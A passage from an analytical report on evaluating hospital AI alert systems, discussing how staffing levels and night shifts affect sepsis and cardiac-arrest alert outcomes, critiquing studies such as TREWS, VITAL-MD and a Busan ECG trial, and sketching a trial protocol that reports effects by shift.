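| Died in hospital | 18 (12%) | 9 (18%) | 27 (13.5%) |
| Staff time on false alerts | 85.5 hours | 21 hours | 106.5 hours |

The hospital meets its target overall, with 72.5% of patients treated in time, but at night the figure is only 38%. The overall review rate and median time also look reassuring because three-quarters of the patients became ill during the day. A study of the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the system flagged 80% of sepsis patients and a quarter of its alerts were correct both during the day and at night.

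The overall rate can improve while care at night gets worse. If day staff treated 135 patients in time and night staff treated 14 the next month, the overall rate would rise to 74.5% and the night rate would fall to 28%.

Neither deaths nor staff time on false alerts would reliably reveal the problem. The death rate is 6 percentage points higher at night, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points lower to 18 points higher. Staff time on false alerts is lower at night, at about 8 minutes per alert compared with 11 by day, but only because night staff left more alerts unreviewed.

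The separate figures also help locate the failure. If night staff reviewed the same share of true and false alerts, they promptly reviewed 28 of the 40 flagged sepsis patients. Only 19 patients received timely treatment, so at least nine of the 28 waited too long despite a prompt review. Reminding nurses to check their alerts wouldn't help those patients, who may have needed a physician to prescribe antibiotics.

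### Why acting on an alert is not enough

Hospitals often count how many alerts staff acted on. This measure counts a needless response to a false alert as a success and a justified dismissal as a failure. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge whether the alert was correct and whether the response was appropriate.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The alerts came from simple rules, not AI, and warned about doses, age or kidney function. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the prescribing physician had responded well.

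| | Right response | Wrong response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert did not suit the patient | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Physicians overrode 355 of the alerts, or 93%, and 340 of those overrides were justified. In total, 92% of the responses were right. But only 28 alerts suited the patient, and physicians responded correctly to 13 of them. In another eight cases, they followed an alert that they should have overridden. Physicians missed more than half of the useful alerts, but readers can't see this from the override rate or the share of right responses, because most of the alerts counted in both figures were useless.

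The study also shows how unreliable automatic records of a response can be. According to the hospital's log, physicians had changed the order after 182 of the 382 alerts. But physicians overrode 355 alerts in total, so at least 155 of those 182 were really overrides, which a hospital relying on the log would have counted as successes. In these cases, physicians had often dropped the prescription and then reissued it within 48 hours.

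The exact percentages apply only to this sample, because the researchers chose alerts that physicians often overrode. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain, since their agreement on whether a response was right had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewing records is better than counting clicks, but it needs clear rules and more than one reviewer.

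### Prompt confirmation and deaths in the TREWS study

The best-known evidence linking staff responses to AI alerts with survival comes from Adams and colleagues (2022), who studied 6,877 sepsis patients at the five TREWS hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports their finding that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

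Prompt confirmation could save lives by leading to earlier antibiotics. Henry and colleagues found that when staff evaluated a sepsis patient's alert within three hours, the median wait for an antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter than when they did not. The difference was 1.85 hours when staff promptly confirmed the alert.

Another plausible explanation is that the patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly had clearer cases. Henry and colleagues found that staff were more likely to dismiss an alert when a sepsis patient lacked key symptoms or had severe illness that could have another cause, so the patients without prompt confirmation probably included more of the difficult cases.

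An invented example shows how large the remaining difference between patients would have to be to explain the whole gap in death rates. Suppose 11% of patients with obvious sepsis die, compared with 22% of those with unclear sepsis, and obvious cases make up 70% of the promptly confirmed group and 40% of the other group. The death rates would then be 14.3% and 17.6%, the same as those implied by the study, even if prompt confirmation had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, so the factors they missed would have to produce a difference this large. That seems unlikely, so clearer cases more plausibly explain part of the gap than all of it.

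Working conditions could explain another part of the difference in survival. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could affect their survival with or without an alert. Staff with time to confirm an alert also have time to give fluids, repeat blood tests and notice complications. Roy Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible, but the researchers call the result an association, not proof of cause.

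Mirugwe describes the study less carefully, as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality", but nobody randomised how clinicians responded to the alerts. The 3.3-point difference also doesn't measure the effect of installing TREWS, because patients in both groups had alerts.

In Jang and colleagues' study of DeepCARS at Pusan National University Hospital, the patients for whom physicians acted died more often than the others because they were sicker. Comparing patients by how staff responded can therefore make the same kind of response appear to save lives in one hospital and cause deaths in another.

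Prompt confirmation is still worth tracking as a sign that staff use the system, but it would make a poor target because staff could reach 100% by confirming every alert as soon as it appeared. More patients would then receive antibiotics they didn't need.

### Criteria that vary with conditions

Some measures make sense only in light of staff's working conditions. The Chicago triage device saved about 22 minutes in work hours and about 3 minutes off-hours, when the queue was probably short. If a regulator required such devices to save at least 10 minutes, this one would fail off-hours simply because there was little waiting time to save. An alert threshold that suits three nurses may produce too many alerts for one. Hospitals have good reason to set different thresholds, or expect different time savings, at different hours and staffing levels.

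The argument is much weaker for the treatment patients receive. A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics as urgently at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. If the invented hospital lowered its night target from 70% to 35% because it had fewer staff, its night results would count as a success even though no patient was better off. It would do better to keep one target and report day and night separately. Managers could then see the shortfall and decide whether to add staff, change the threshold or send the alerts to someone else. Henry and colleagues suggest extra support teams at the busiest hours.

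Results become harder to compare when every hospital measures success in its own way, and even results from the same hospital can be hard to compare. An earlier study at Samsung Medical Center reported an override rate of 61.9%, while a later one by Park, Chae and colleagues reported 92.9%. They attribute much of the difference to their broader definition of an override, though they had also selected different alerts and the hospital had changed its drug database.

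But a single average is also an unfair way to compare hospitals. Suppose a second hospital treats 88% of its sepsis patients in time by day and 44% at night, better than the first hospital's 84% and 38%. If half of its patients become ill at night, its overall rate is only 66%, and it misses the 70% target that the first hospital meets. With the first hospital's mix of day and night patients, the second hospital's rate would be 77%. This correction requires both hospitals to report day and night results separately and define timely treatment in the same way.

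Developers could also use working conditions as an excuse to blame every failure on the hospital. Epic responded to criticism of its sepsis model by saying that other organisations had used it successfully with different workflows. That may well be true, but it helps a buyer only if the developer describes the necessary workflow before the sale. Hospitals, in turn, are tempted to blame the software for delays caused by short staffing.

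A contract can reduce both problems. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) advises hospitals buying a system to discuss who is responsible for monitoring it. Hospitals should also ask whether the developer will test it on patients like theirs. The contract could also state the staffing the system needs, for example a nurse who can review each alert within 30 minutes. If the hospital provides that nurse and patients still don't benefit, the developer can't blame staffing. A hospital that can't provide the nurse knows before it pays that the system may not work there.

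The most serious objection concerns selective reporting. Five measures, each reported for weekday days, weekday nights, weekend days and weekend nights, give 20 results. If a system had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant finding at the usual 5% level would be 64%. In practice the results would be correlated, so the true chance is probably lower, but a developer could still report only the most favourable of the 20.

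The choice of time limit also affects how large the benefit appears. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in the Thai sepsis trial, the share of patients given antibiotics within one hour was about 8.3 percentage points higher in the alert group, while the share given them within three hours was about 5.5 points higher. Both figures are favourable, but a developer who could choose the time limit after seeing the results would advertise the 8.3-point difference.

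Hospitals can answer all three objections in much the same way, by agreeing on one primary outcome, defined the same way everywhere, and fixing the conditions and cut-offs before anyone sees the results. For a sepsis system, the primary outcome could be the share of all sepsis patients who receive the right treatment within three hours of onset. Each hospital would report it separately for day and night, and for shifts above and below a stated number of patients per nurse. It would also publish deaths, review rates and adverse effects on other patients, whether or not the results were favourable. The TREWS researchers took their three-hour limit from treatment recommendations, which is safer than choosing whichever limit gives the best result.

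Results are less certain under this plan because the groups are smaller. The invented night rate of 38% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 51%. One month of data is enough to show that nights are worse than days, but the hospital would need many more months to detect a change of five percentage points. It should therefore divide the data only by a few conditions that it has good reason to expect will matter, rather than by every hour and ward.

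### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Official bodies increasingly want evidence from AI systems in use, but they rarely say which working conditions to record.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how hospitals, developers and others measure the performance of AI medical devices after installation. It noted that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. Its questions covered performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, signs that a device needs closer checks, and how clinicians' use affects performance over time. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The document is neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules.

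The FDA named several influences on performance, including changes in clinical practice, patients, data and health care infrastructure, as well as user behaviour and fit with workflow. It did not name staffing levels or shifts. Respondents could raise these under user behaviour or workflow, but the questions do not require it.

The request focuses on drift, meaning changes in performance over time. Drift checks usually compare one period with an earlier one, so they could miss a problem that has existed from the start. If the invented hospital treated 84% of patients in time by day and 38% at night every month, its overall rate would stay at 72.5% and would not trigger a drift alarm.

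In November 2025, the American Heart Association, a charity that publishes clinical guidance, issued the science advisory *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025). The advisory calls for checks in proportion to each tool's risk. The association said in its news release (American Heart Association, 2025) that the FDA had cleared hundreds of health care AI tools but that only a fraction had been rigorously evaluated for clinical impact, fairness or bias.

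*Top Things to Know* (St. Laurent, 2025), the association's summary of the advisory, lists three phases of evaluation (before deployment, during implementation and afterwards) and four principles for overseeing AI, one of which is demonstrable usefulness and clinical effectiveness. It warns that existing evaluation frameworks are hard to use, particularly for health systems with fewer resources. It comes close to discussing staffing when it states that valuable AI requires innovation in the "capacity to act on new information", but it doesn't mention staffing levels or shifts, or recommend reporting results separately for them.

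In their 2025 guidance, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommend monitoring that suits the risk and the setting, with more frequent checks of tools that influence clinical decisions. They also tell hospitals to assess outcomes relevant to each use. A hospital could reasonably take this to include treatment times at night, but the section on monitoring doesn't mention shifts or staffing levels.

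In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certification for hospitals and health systems. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the certification's standards include monitoring safety, effectiveness and responsible use. The commission certifies the organisation, not its AI products, so a certificate doesn't show that any particular system helps patients there. The published description of the standards doesn't mention staffing or shifts.

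IHI mentions staffing only for the people who do the monitoring. It says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively, and that many rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. At a minimum, it wants hospitals to report specified measures on a fixed schedule and set thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether to keep a tool. A hospital could apply such a threshold to nights alone, for example by reviewing the system whenever the night treatment rate stays below 60% for three months.

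Reporting results separately for day and night should add little work, since alert logs and drug records normally include the time. Reporting them by staffing level takes more effort because the hospital has to link those records to its rosters. Even then, the rosters may not show who was free to respond.

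## How study protocols handle staffing and shifts

Official bodies rarely say which working conditions to record, so researchers have to decide in the study's protocol, which sets out in advance whom to study, what to measure and how to analyse the results. They can use a condition such as staffing in five ways.

| Use | Example | Can it show numerically that the AI's effect varies? |
|---|---|---|
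| Restriction | Admit only hospitals with similar staffing | No |
| Adjustment | Correct the overall result for the number of nurses on duty | No |
| Separate results | Report the AI's effect on short-staffed and well-staffed shifts | Yes, but chance may explain the gap |
| Moderator test | Estimate how much the effect differs between those shifts | Yes, with a margin of error |
| Observation and interviews | Watch a night shift and ask nurses why they left an alert | No, but it can suggest reasons |

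Researchers can count the nurses on every shift, adjust for that count in their analysis and still produce only one overall result. That result does not show how the AI performs on short-staffed shifts.

### Adjusting for staffing and testing its influence

One extra term in an equation separates a moderator test from an adjustment:

Outcome = b₀ + b₁·AI + b₂·staffing + b₃·AI·staffing

AI is 1 for patients on a ward with alerts and 0 for the others. Staffing is 1 on a well-staffed ward and 0 on a short-staffed one. For the earlier invented example of two wards, each with 100 deteriorating patients, the equation is

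Patients treated in time = 20 + 14·AI + 52·staffing − 5·AI·staffing

The short-staffed ward treats 20 patients in time without alerts (b₀), and the alerts add 14 (b₁). Without alerts, the well-staffed ward treats 52 more patients in time than the short-staffed one (b₂). The alerts add only 9 patients on the well-staffed ward, so the difference between their effects on the two wards (b₃) is 9 − 14 = −5. If b₃ were 0, the alerts would help both wards equally.

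Researchers who adjust only for staffing leave out the last term. In this example, they would report that alerts help 11.5 more patients per 100, which isn't true of either ward.

The result also depends on whether researchers compare effects by subtraction or by division. Suppose alerts cut the death rate from 10% to 8% on one ward and from 5% to 4% on another. The relative reduction is 20% on both, so a test based on ratios would find no moderator. But the alerts save two patients per 100 on the first ward and one per 100 on the second. A hospital that can afford alerts on only one ward needs to know this difference. Researchers should therefore state in the protocol which comparison they will use.

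### How many patients a moderator test needs

An estimate's variance measures how much it would change by chance if researchers repeated the study. Suppose a trial has N patients, half of them with AI, and the outcome has a variance of σ² between patients. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 patients, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

If half the patients in each group are on short-staffed wards, a moderator test compares four averages, each from N/4 patients. The variance of b₃ is

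4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

This is four times as large, so the researchers need about four times as many patients to detect the same difference. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many again, or about 16 times the original number.

A difference between the two kinds of ward that is as large as the average effect is a big difference. If alerts raise timely treatment by 10 percentage points on average, the effects on the two kinds of ward would have to differ by 10 points, for example 15 and 5. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have about a 29% chance of detecting that difference, and a 10% chance of detecting one half as large, such as 12.5 and 7.5. A non-significant result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that staffing doesn't matter.

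Unequal groups make the test even harder. If a share p of patients fall under the condition, the multiplier is 1/(p(1 − p)), compared with 4 for equal groups. It is about 5 if a quarter of patients become ill at night, and about 11 if a tenth become ill on days when the hospital is unusually full.

### Hospitals, nights and alert counts

A trial with thousands of patients can still provide very little evidence about a condition, such as staffing, that varies only between hospitals. Suppose a trial includes two well-staffed and two short-staffed hospitals, and the AI helps most at the two short-staffed ones. There are six ways to choose two hospitals out of four, so this would happen one time in six even if staffing made no difference. Recruiting more patients at each hospital wouldn't change that. With four hospitals of each kind, the chance would fall to 1 in 70, but the short-staffed hospitals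 might also have older equipment or sicker patients, which could explain the result.

Staffing that varies from shift to shift is easier to study, because researchers can compare each hospital with itself. But patients who deteriorate at night may differ from those who deteriorate by day. If nurses check less often at night, patients may be sicker by the time the system flags them. If alerts then save more lives at night, the reason could be that fewer staff are there to notice a problem unaided, or that the flagged patients have more to gain from treatment.

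Randomisation doesn't separate these explanations, because it determines which wards have the AI but not when patients deteriorate. A test may correctly find that the effect is larger at night without showing what another night nurse would add. Researchers can reduce the problem by also allowing the AI's effect to vary with severity of illness. To measure the effect of staffing, they would have to randomise staffing too, for instance by giving some wards alerts, some an extra night nurse, some both and some neither.

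The number of alerts is a risky moderator because the AI changes it. Suppose researchers call a shift busy if it has more than five alerts. They compare 100 shifts before a new AI system with 100 shifts after it, all with the same number of patients. In each period, the death rate is 10% on 30 hard shifts and 4% on the other 70. The old warning score produces many false alarms, so the 30 hard shifts and 30 of the ordinary ones count as busy, and the death rate on busy shifts is 7%. The new system produces fewer false alarms, so only the hard shifts count as busy, and their death rate is 10%. The AI seems to have made busy shifts deadlier, although the total number of deaths hasn't changed.

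To avoid this, researchers can measure workload in a way the AI can't affect, such as patients per nurse at the start of the shift. They can also run the old score silently in both periods and count the alerts it would have sent.

### Restriction and adjustment in VITAL-MD

VITAL-MD, the Korean trial of the cardiac arrest predictor DeepCARS, relies mainly on restriction and adjustment. It is a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals switch to the new system one after another in random order. All four hospitals went without the alerts for the first 2.4 months and had them for the last 2.4. Before each switch, DeepCARS calculated scores that clinicians couldn't see, so the researchers can identify which patients would have triggered an alert. Recruitment ended in March 2026, Kim and colleagues published the protocol in October, and they expect results in 2027.

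The researchers considered six university hospitals. They wanted hospitals with about 850 beds, similar working hours for the rapid response team and no previous use of DeepCARS. They excluded two that had closed their response teams for financial reasons.

This selection makes the hospitals easier to compare, but the trial can't show whether the AI works without a response team. Kim and colleagues write that a positive result would be direct evidence for settings with limited resources or staff. That is fair for hospitals that can't afford extra staff to screen the alerts, since the trial added none, but it doesn't apply to hospitals like the two they excluded.

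It is also unclear how all four hospitals meet the third criterion. One of them is Inha University Hospital, where Park and colleagues had already studied how staff responded to DeepCARS alerts in 2023. The hospital may have switched the system off afterwards, but the protocol doesn't explain this. If staff there had learned from the earlier alerts, the usual-care period would look better and the AI's benefit would look smaller.

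Some evidence comes from hospitals with fewer resources. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covers 164,761 admissions to three smaller Korean hospitals, a type of hospital that often lacks the money and staff to maintain a response team. The hospitals introduced DeepCARS at different times, and cardiac arrests on the wards then fell by 21% (95% confidence interval 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital by 15%. The order of introduction wasn't random, so other changes could have contributed. If VITAL-MD finds a different effect, comparing the two studies won't show whether staffing explains the difference, because their designs and patients also differ.

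The VITAL-MD researchers will adjust for the day of the week, the season, the number of staff physicians, the share of beds in use and several measures of the patient's health. Their list omits the number of nurses, although nurses usually take the vital signs that DeepCARS uses to calculate its score. It also omits the hour, so the adjustment wouldn't distinguish an alert at noon from one at midnight on the same day, although Inha's response team was off duty at night in 2023.

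Adjusting for physician numbers could still matter because the trial began 14 months after Korea's resident physicians resigned. In a stepped-wedge trial, more hospitals have the AI in later months. If doctors returned during the year, their return could improve outcomes while the AI alerts were being rolled out. The trial's model also accounts for time, which removes the effect of changes that affected all four hospitals equally.

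The trial sensibly keeps alert numbers from distorting the comparison by having each hospital choose a threshold that would produce about as many alerts as its existing system. The software also suppresses repeat alerts for the same patient on the same calendar day. This reduces interruptions, but a patient who triggers an alert at 8 a.m. and gets worse at 10 p.m. won't trigger another one until after midnight, so the evening team gets no new warning.

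The protocol also specifies an estimand, the exact effect the study aims to estimate. Here, it is how being admitted to a hospital while it has the AI affects ward cardiac arrests, whether or not clinicians follow the alerts. This suits a hospital deciding whether to install the system, because the estimate includes the effects of slow and missing responses. However, it will average over all staffing levels in these hospitals during the year. The effect on patients whose alerts come while the response team is off duty would be a different estimand.

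The main analysis planned by Kim and colleagues includes only patients whose score crosses the alert threshold. Once the system is live, clinicians can also see scores below the threshold. If they treat some of those patients early enough to prevent an alert, the patients who still cross the threshold will be sicker on average than those who crossed it before the system went live, and the AI will look less useful. Kim and colleagues also plan an analysis of all ward patients, which avoids this problem.

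The researchers will compare results for patients with and without sepsis, for surgical and other patients, and across loosely described "clinical contexts". The main text doesn't mention a test of whether the effect varies with staffing, but the statistical analysis plan, which they published as an appendix, may include one. They are collecting staffing data, so they could test this, but they don't list staffing among the data they plan to share from March 2027.

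A staffing test would probably have little chance of detecting a difference. The trial needs 7,002 patients above the alert threshold to detect a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0%. By the rule above, it would need about 28,000 to detect a difference in effect of the same size between two staffing levels, and 112,000 to detect a difference half that size.

Even the overall effect may be hard to detect. If the true reduction is 21%, as in the smaller hospitals, the trial has only about a 28% chance of detecting it, instead of the planned 80%. The assumed rate of 6.7% may also be too high. In Park and colleagues' study, which Kim and colleagues cite as one basis for this rate, about 2% of flagged patients had a cardiac arrest when staff did not respond within 24 hours. With a starting rate of 2%, the trial would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a 40% reduction. These calculations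 are approximate, and thresholds that select sicker patients would raise the chance of detecting an effect.

Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS. The company also hosts the trial database. To limit its influence, outside statisticians will analyse the results, VUNO's staff can't see outcome data until the database is final, and the funders can't edit or delay publication.

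### Separate results by shift in Busan

An emergency department can't easily limit a study to one kind of shift, but it can switch the AI on and off every other day. Choi, Kim and colleagues did this at a hospital in Busan throughout 2024 (*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, 2026). The software checks electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, for STEMI, a type of heart attack usually caused by a clot that completely blocks an artery. Doctors saw the AI's reading immediately for 761 patients and recorded their own reading first for the other 763.

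Alternating study groups by day is a simple way to balance staffing between them. Over two weeks, each day of the week falls once in each group, and gradual changes such as Korea's doctor shortage affect both groups about equally. Choi and colleagues also adjusted for shift, weekend and month, and planned separate analyses for day and night and for weekdays and weekends. They used the separate analyses to check that the main result held under different conditions, which is easier than showing that the effect differs between them.

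In Choi and colleagues' study, the average time from arrival to the procedure that opens the blocked artery with a small balloon was 40.0 minutes on AI days and 47.3 on other days. The AI saved 3.3 minutes for patients with typical symptoms, such as chest pain, and 14.8 minutes for those with atypical symptoms, such as dizziness. Only the second saving was statistically significant. Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI helps more in difficult cases, which is reasonable. But the difference between the two savings, calculated from the published figures, is 11.5 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 24, which includes zero. As with the Chicago triage device, a significant saving in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't establish that the two differ.

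Alternating days should also have produced more similar groups. Women made up 63% of patients on ordinary days and 48% on AI days, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one in a million studies of this size. Either something other than the alternating schedule influenced which patients entered the study, or the data contain errors. A larger share of patients on AI days were in the most urgent category (43.5%, compared with 36.7%), which could have led to faster treatment.

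The accuracy results come from only 118 ECGs. The AI detected 58 of the 60 STEMIs and doctors detected 41, but the AI raised 14 false alarms on the other 58 ECGs, compared with 9 by doctors. Some of the statistics are wrong. For example, the paper reports a P value of 0.027 for the difference in sensitivity, but the counts imply one below 0.001.

False alarms are a good reason to test whether results differ by shift. Choi and colleagues note that a false STEMI alarm can call in the heart team unnecessarily, which does more harm outside normal hours, when fewer staff are available. They couldn't measure how often this happened. The average time to treatment at night could therefore improve while other patients are harmed.

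### Who receives the alert at Stanford

Holdsworth's protocol for Stanford's deterioration alerts deliberately varied which staff received them. After a 10-month baseline, physicians in six medical units would receive the alerts first, and nurses would then start receiving them too, one unit at a time. Unlike the early-warning trials described earlier, this design could have shown whether alerting nurses as well as physicians helps patients.

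The researchers also planned to conduct about 20 interviews, review 10% of the flagged patients' records and measure the time from an alert to the end of the team's response. They did not plan to test whether the effect varied by staffing level or shift.

The protocol's sample-size calculation shows how the order in which units start can bias a study. If every unit had the same rate of rapid response calls, the study could detect a reduction in calls as small as 25%. If rates differed, it could detect a reduction as small as 18% when the units with the fewest calls started first, but only reductions of 30% or more when the units with the most calls did. This is probably because the first units to start contribute the most months with the full intervention. If these units always have fewer calls, the average falls even if the alerts do nothing. Comparing each unit with its own baseline largely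 avoids this bias, and the same comparison is needed when well-staffed wards volunteer to start first.

The question about nurses remains unanswered in the published results. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) analysed four units where alerts went to both nurses and physicians. It compared patients whose highest score was just below the alert threshold of 65 with patients who just crossed it. Patients with scores of 64 and 66 should be nearly alike, but only the score of 66 triggers an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is good evidence that the alert caused it.

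At the threshold, the share of patients who needed the rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). This result is based on 963 patients with scores within seven points of the threshold, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included scores more than nine points away. The death rate was almost unchanged, though the study was too small to rule out an important difference. Each alert also prompted the nurse and physician to meet and work through a checklist, so Gallo and colleagues credit the whole intervention rather than the model alone. A meeting could also replace a call to the response team without improving the patient's condition.

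The same method could compare the alerts' effects by day and by night, but this study has too few patients. If half the alerts came at night, the two effects would have to differ by about 19 percentage points, nearly twice the overall effect, to reach statistical significance.

### Observation, interviews and simulation

Researchers who have too few patients for a statistical test can still learn from watching a few shifts. Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened a command centre in November 2019. Up to 30 staff sit facing eight large screens, where software shows the state of the hospital and warns of problems such as delays. The study protocol, *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an Artificial Intelligence Command Centre* (Johnson, Benn and colleagues, 2021), called for observation periods of up to four hours, spread across weekdays, weekends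 and different times of day. The observations had to include at least three shifts and three team handovers.

The statistical part of the study used monthly totals from Bradford and a comparison hospital. These totals can't show whether the centre helped at night, so any evidence about shifts had to come from observation.

*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) shows how conditions can disrupt a careful study plan. The pandemic began a few months after the centre opened, and the comparison hospital copied parts of it, so the researchers could not separate the centre's effect from these events. Mebrahtu (2023) reports marginal improvements in mortality and readmissions, but these could have had many causes. The pandemic also limited access to staff, and the team completed 19 of up to 40 planned interviews at the two hospitals.

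The 72 hours of observation and the interviews still revealed problems that monthly totals would have missed. Ward staff felt watched and feared unwelcome interventions from the centre. Records were often out of date, so staff had to check the screens against other systems and what colleagues told them. These findings suggest that such software could work less well on shifts when nobody has time to update the records, but the study did not measure this.

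The timing of alerts differs between Duke University's hospitals. One hospital uses NEWS, a points-based score that sends alerts to bedside nurses at any hour. The other uses a machine-learning score, shown as a red, yellow or green category, mainly to charge nurses and only around the 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. shift changes. Developers chose this timing after nurses ignored 86% of the earlier NEWS alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, 2026) describes a project to find out why staff adopt one system or ignore another.

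A direct comparison of the two hospitals wouldn't isolate the effect of timing, because the scores, the recipients and the hospitals differ too. Instead, ten staff members met in three sessions to draw a diagram of what influences their use of the alerts. The researchers are turning the diagram into a simulation, which can include feedback. For example, nurses who see many false alarms may stop responding, then see fewer cases where an alert helped, and so trust the alerts even less. The equation with b₃ has no such loop, because the effect of staffing is fixed in it.

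A simulation built this way shows what would follow if the staff's account were right, and the researchers still have to compare it with what happens on the wards. The simulation results are not yet available. If they suggest that timing matters, Duke could randomly assign wards to see the same score either continuously or only at shift changes.

Researchers can also simulate clinical work. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* (Logan Ellis, 2026), at least 30 clinicians imagine that they are on call and rank real emergency patients by urgency, first without a risk score and then with one. The study is about agreement between clinicians and software, but a similar exercise could randomly assign half the clinicians a heavier workload, through a strict time limit or more patients. Such random assignment is rarely possible in a hospital.

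### Reporting guidelines

Three guidelines list what researchers should include when they describe a clinical study of AI. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, CONSORT-AI covers trial results, and DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in which clinicians first use a system with patients.

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require researchers to describe the intended users, their place in the patient's care, the expertise they need, what a site must have to run the system, and how its output contributes to decisions. DECIDE-AI covers daily work in more detail, including the setting, how researchers recruited and trained the users, when in the workflow they used the system, and how closely they followed the intended procedure.

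None of the three reporting guidelines has a separate item for staffing levels or shift patterns. A careful researcher could include them under setting or workflow, but a paper can meet the requirements by describing its hospital only as a large teaching hospital with a response team. Choi and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI but acknowledge that they did not fully record each clinician's experience. Kim and colleagues used SPIRIT 2025, the general guideline for trial protocols.

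The guidelines also cover only what researchers report. A complete description of night staffing helps readers judge whether a result applies to their hospital, but it can't show whether the AI's effect differs at night unless the researchers planned to measure that.

### A protocol passage for a ward alert

The passage below is for an invented trial of a sepsis alert. The trial compares each ward's short-staffed nights with its better-staffed nights, and does the same for days, so that differences between hospitals or between day and night aren't mistaken for an effect of staffing.

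Twelve hospitals will switch on a sepsis alert one after another, in random order, over 18 months, after first running the software without showing its output to staff. The primary outcome is whether a ward patient with sepsis receives the right treatment within three hours of onset. Two reviewers who don't know whether the alert was on will date the onset from the patient's record. The analysis will include every patient with sepsis, even if the software misses them or staff don't respond, except those who had already chosen comfort care only. Patients who die untreated within three hours will count as not treated in time. The researchers will measure staffing as patients per registered nurse at work on the ward at the start of the shift in which sepsis begins. A shift is short-staffed if this number is above the ward's median for the same type of shift, day or night, in the year before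 the trial. Hospitals will not use the software's scores to decide how many nurses a ward has. Shift-change windows run from 6:30 to 8:00 a.m. and from 6:30 to 8:00 p.m., and a surge day is one on which the emergency department has more patients at noon than on 90% of days in the year before the trial. Neither definition depends on the number of alerts. A clinician who can prescribe antibiotics should see the patient within 60 minutes of an alert. If nobody acknowledges the alert, the software will notify the charge nurse after 15 minutes and the rapid response team after 30, or the on-call physician when the team is off duty. The main staffing analysis will estimate b₃, the difference in percentage points between the alert's effect on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts, accounting for hospital, calendar month, day or night, and severity of illness. A second analysis will also let the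 alert's effect vary with severity and between day and night, to check whether these explain the difference. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. A simple trial would need about 3,100 patients with sepsis if about half receive timely treatment, but the researchers will recruit 6,200 to allow for similarities between patients in the same hospital and changes over time. They will check this number by simulation before the trial starts. They will report results for shift-change windows and surge days with confidence intervals, but treat them as exploratory because these groups are small. They will publish b₃ whatever its size, but will not present it as the effect of adding nurses, because staffing is not randomly assigned.
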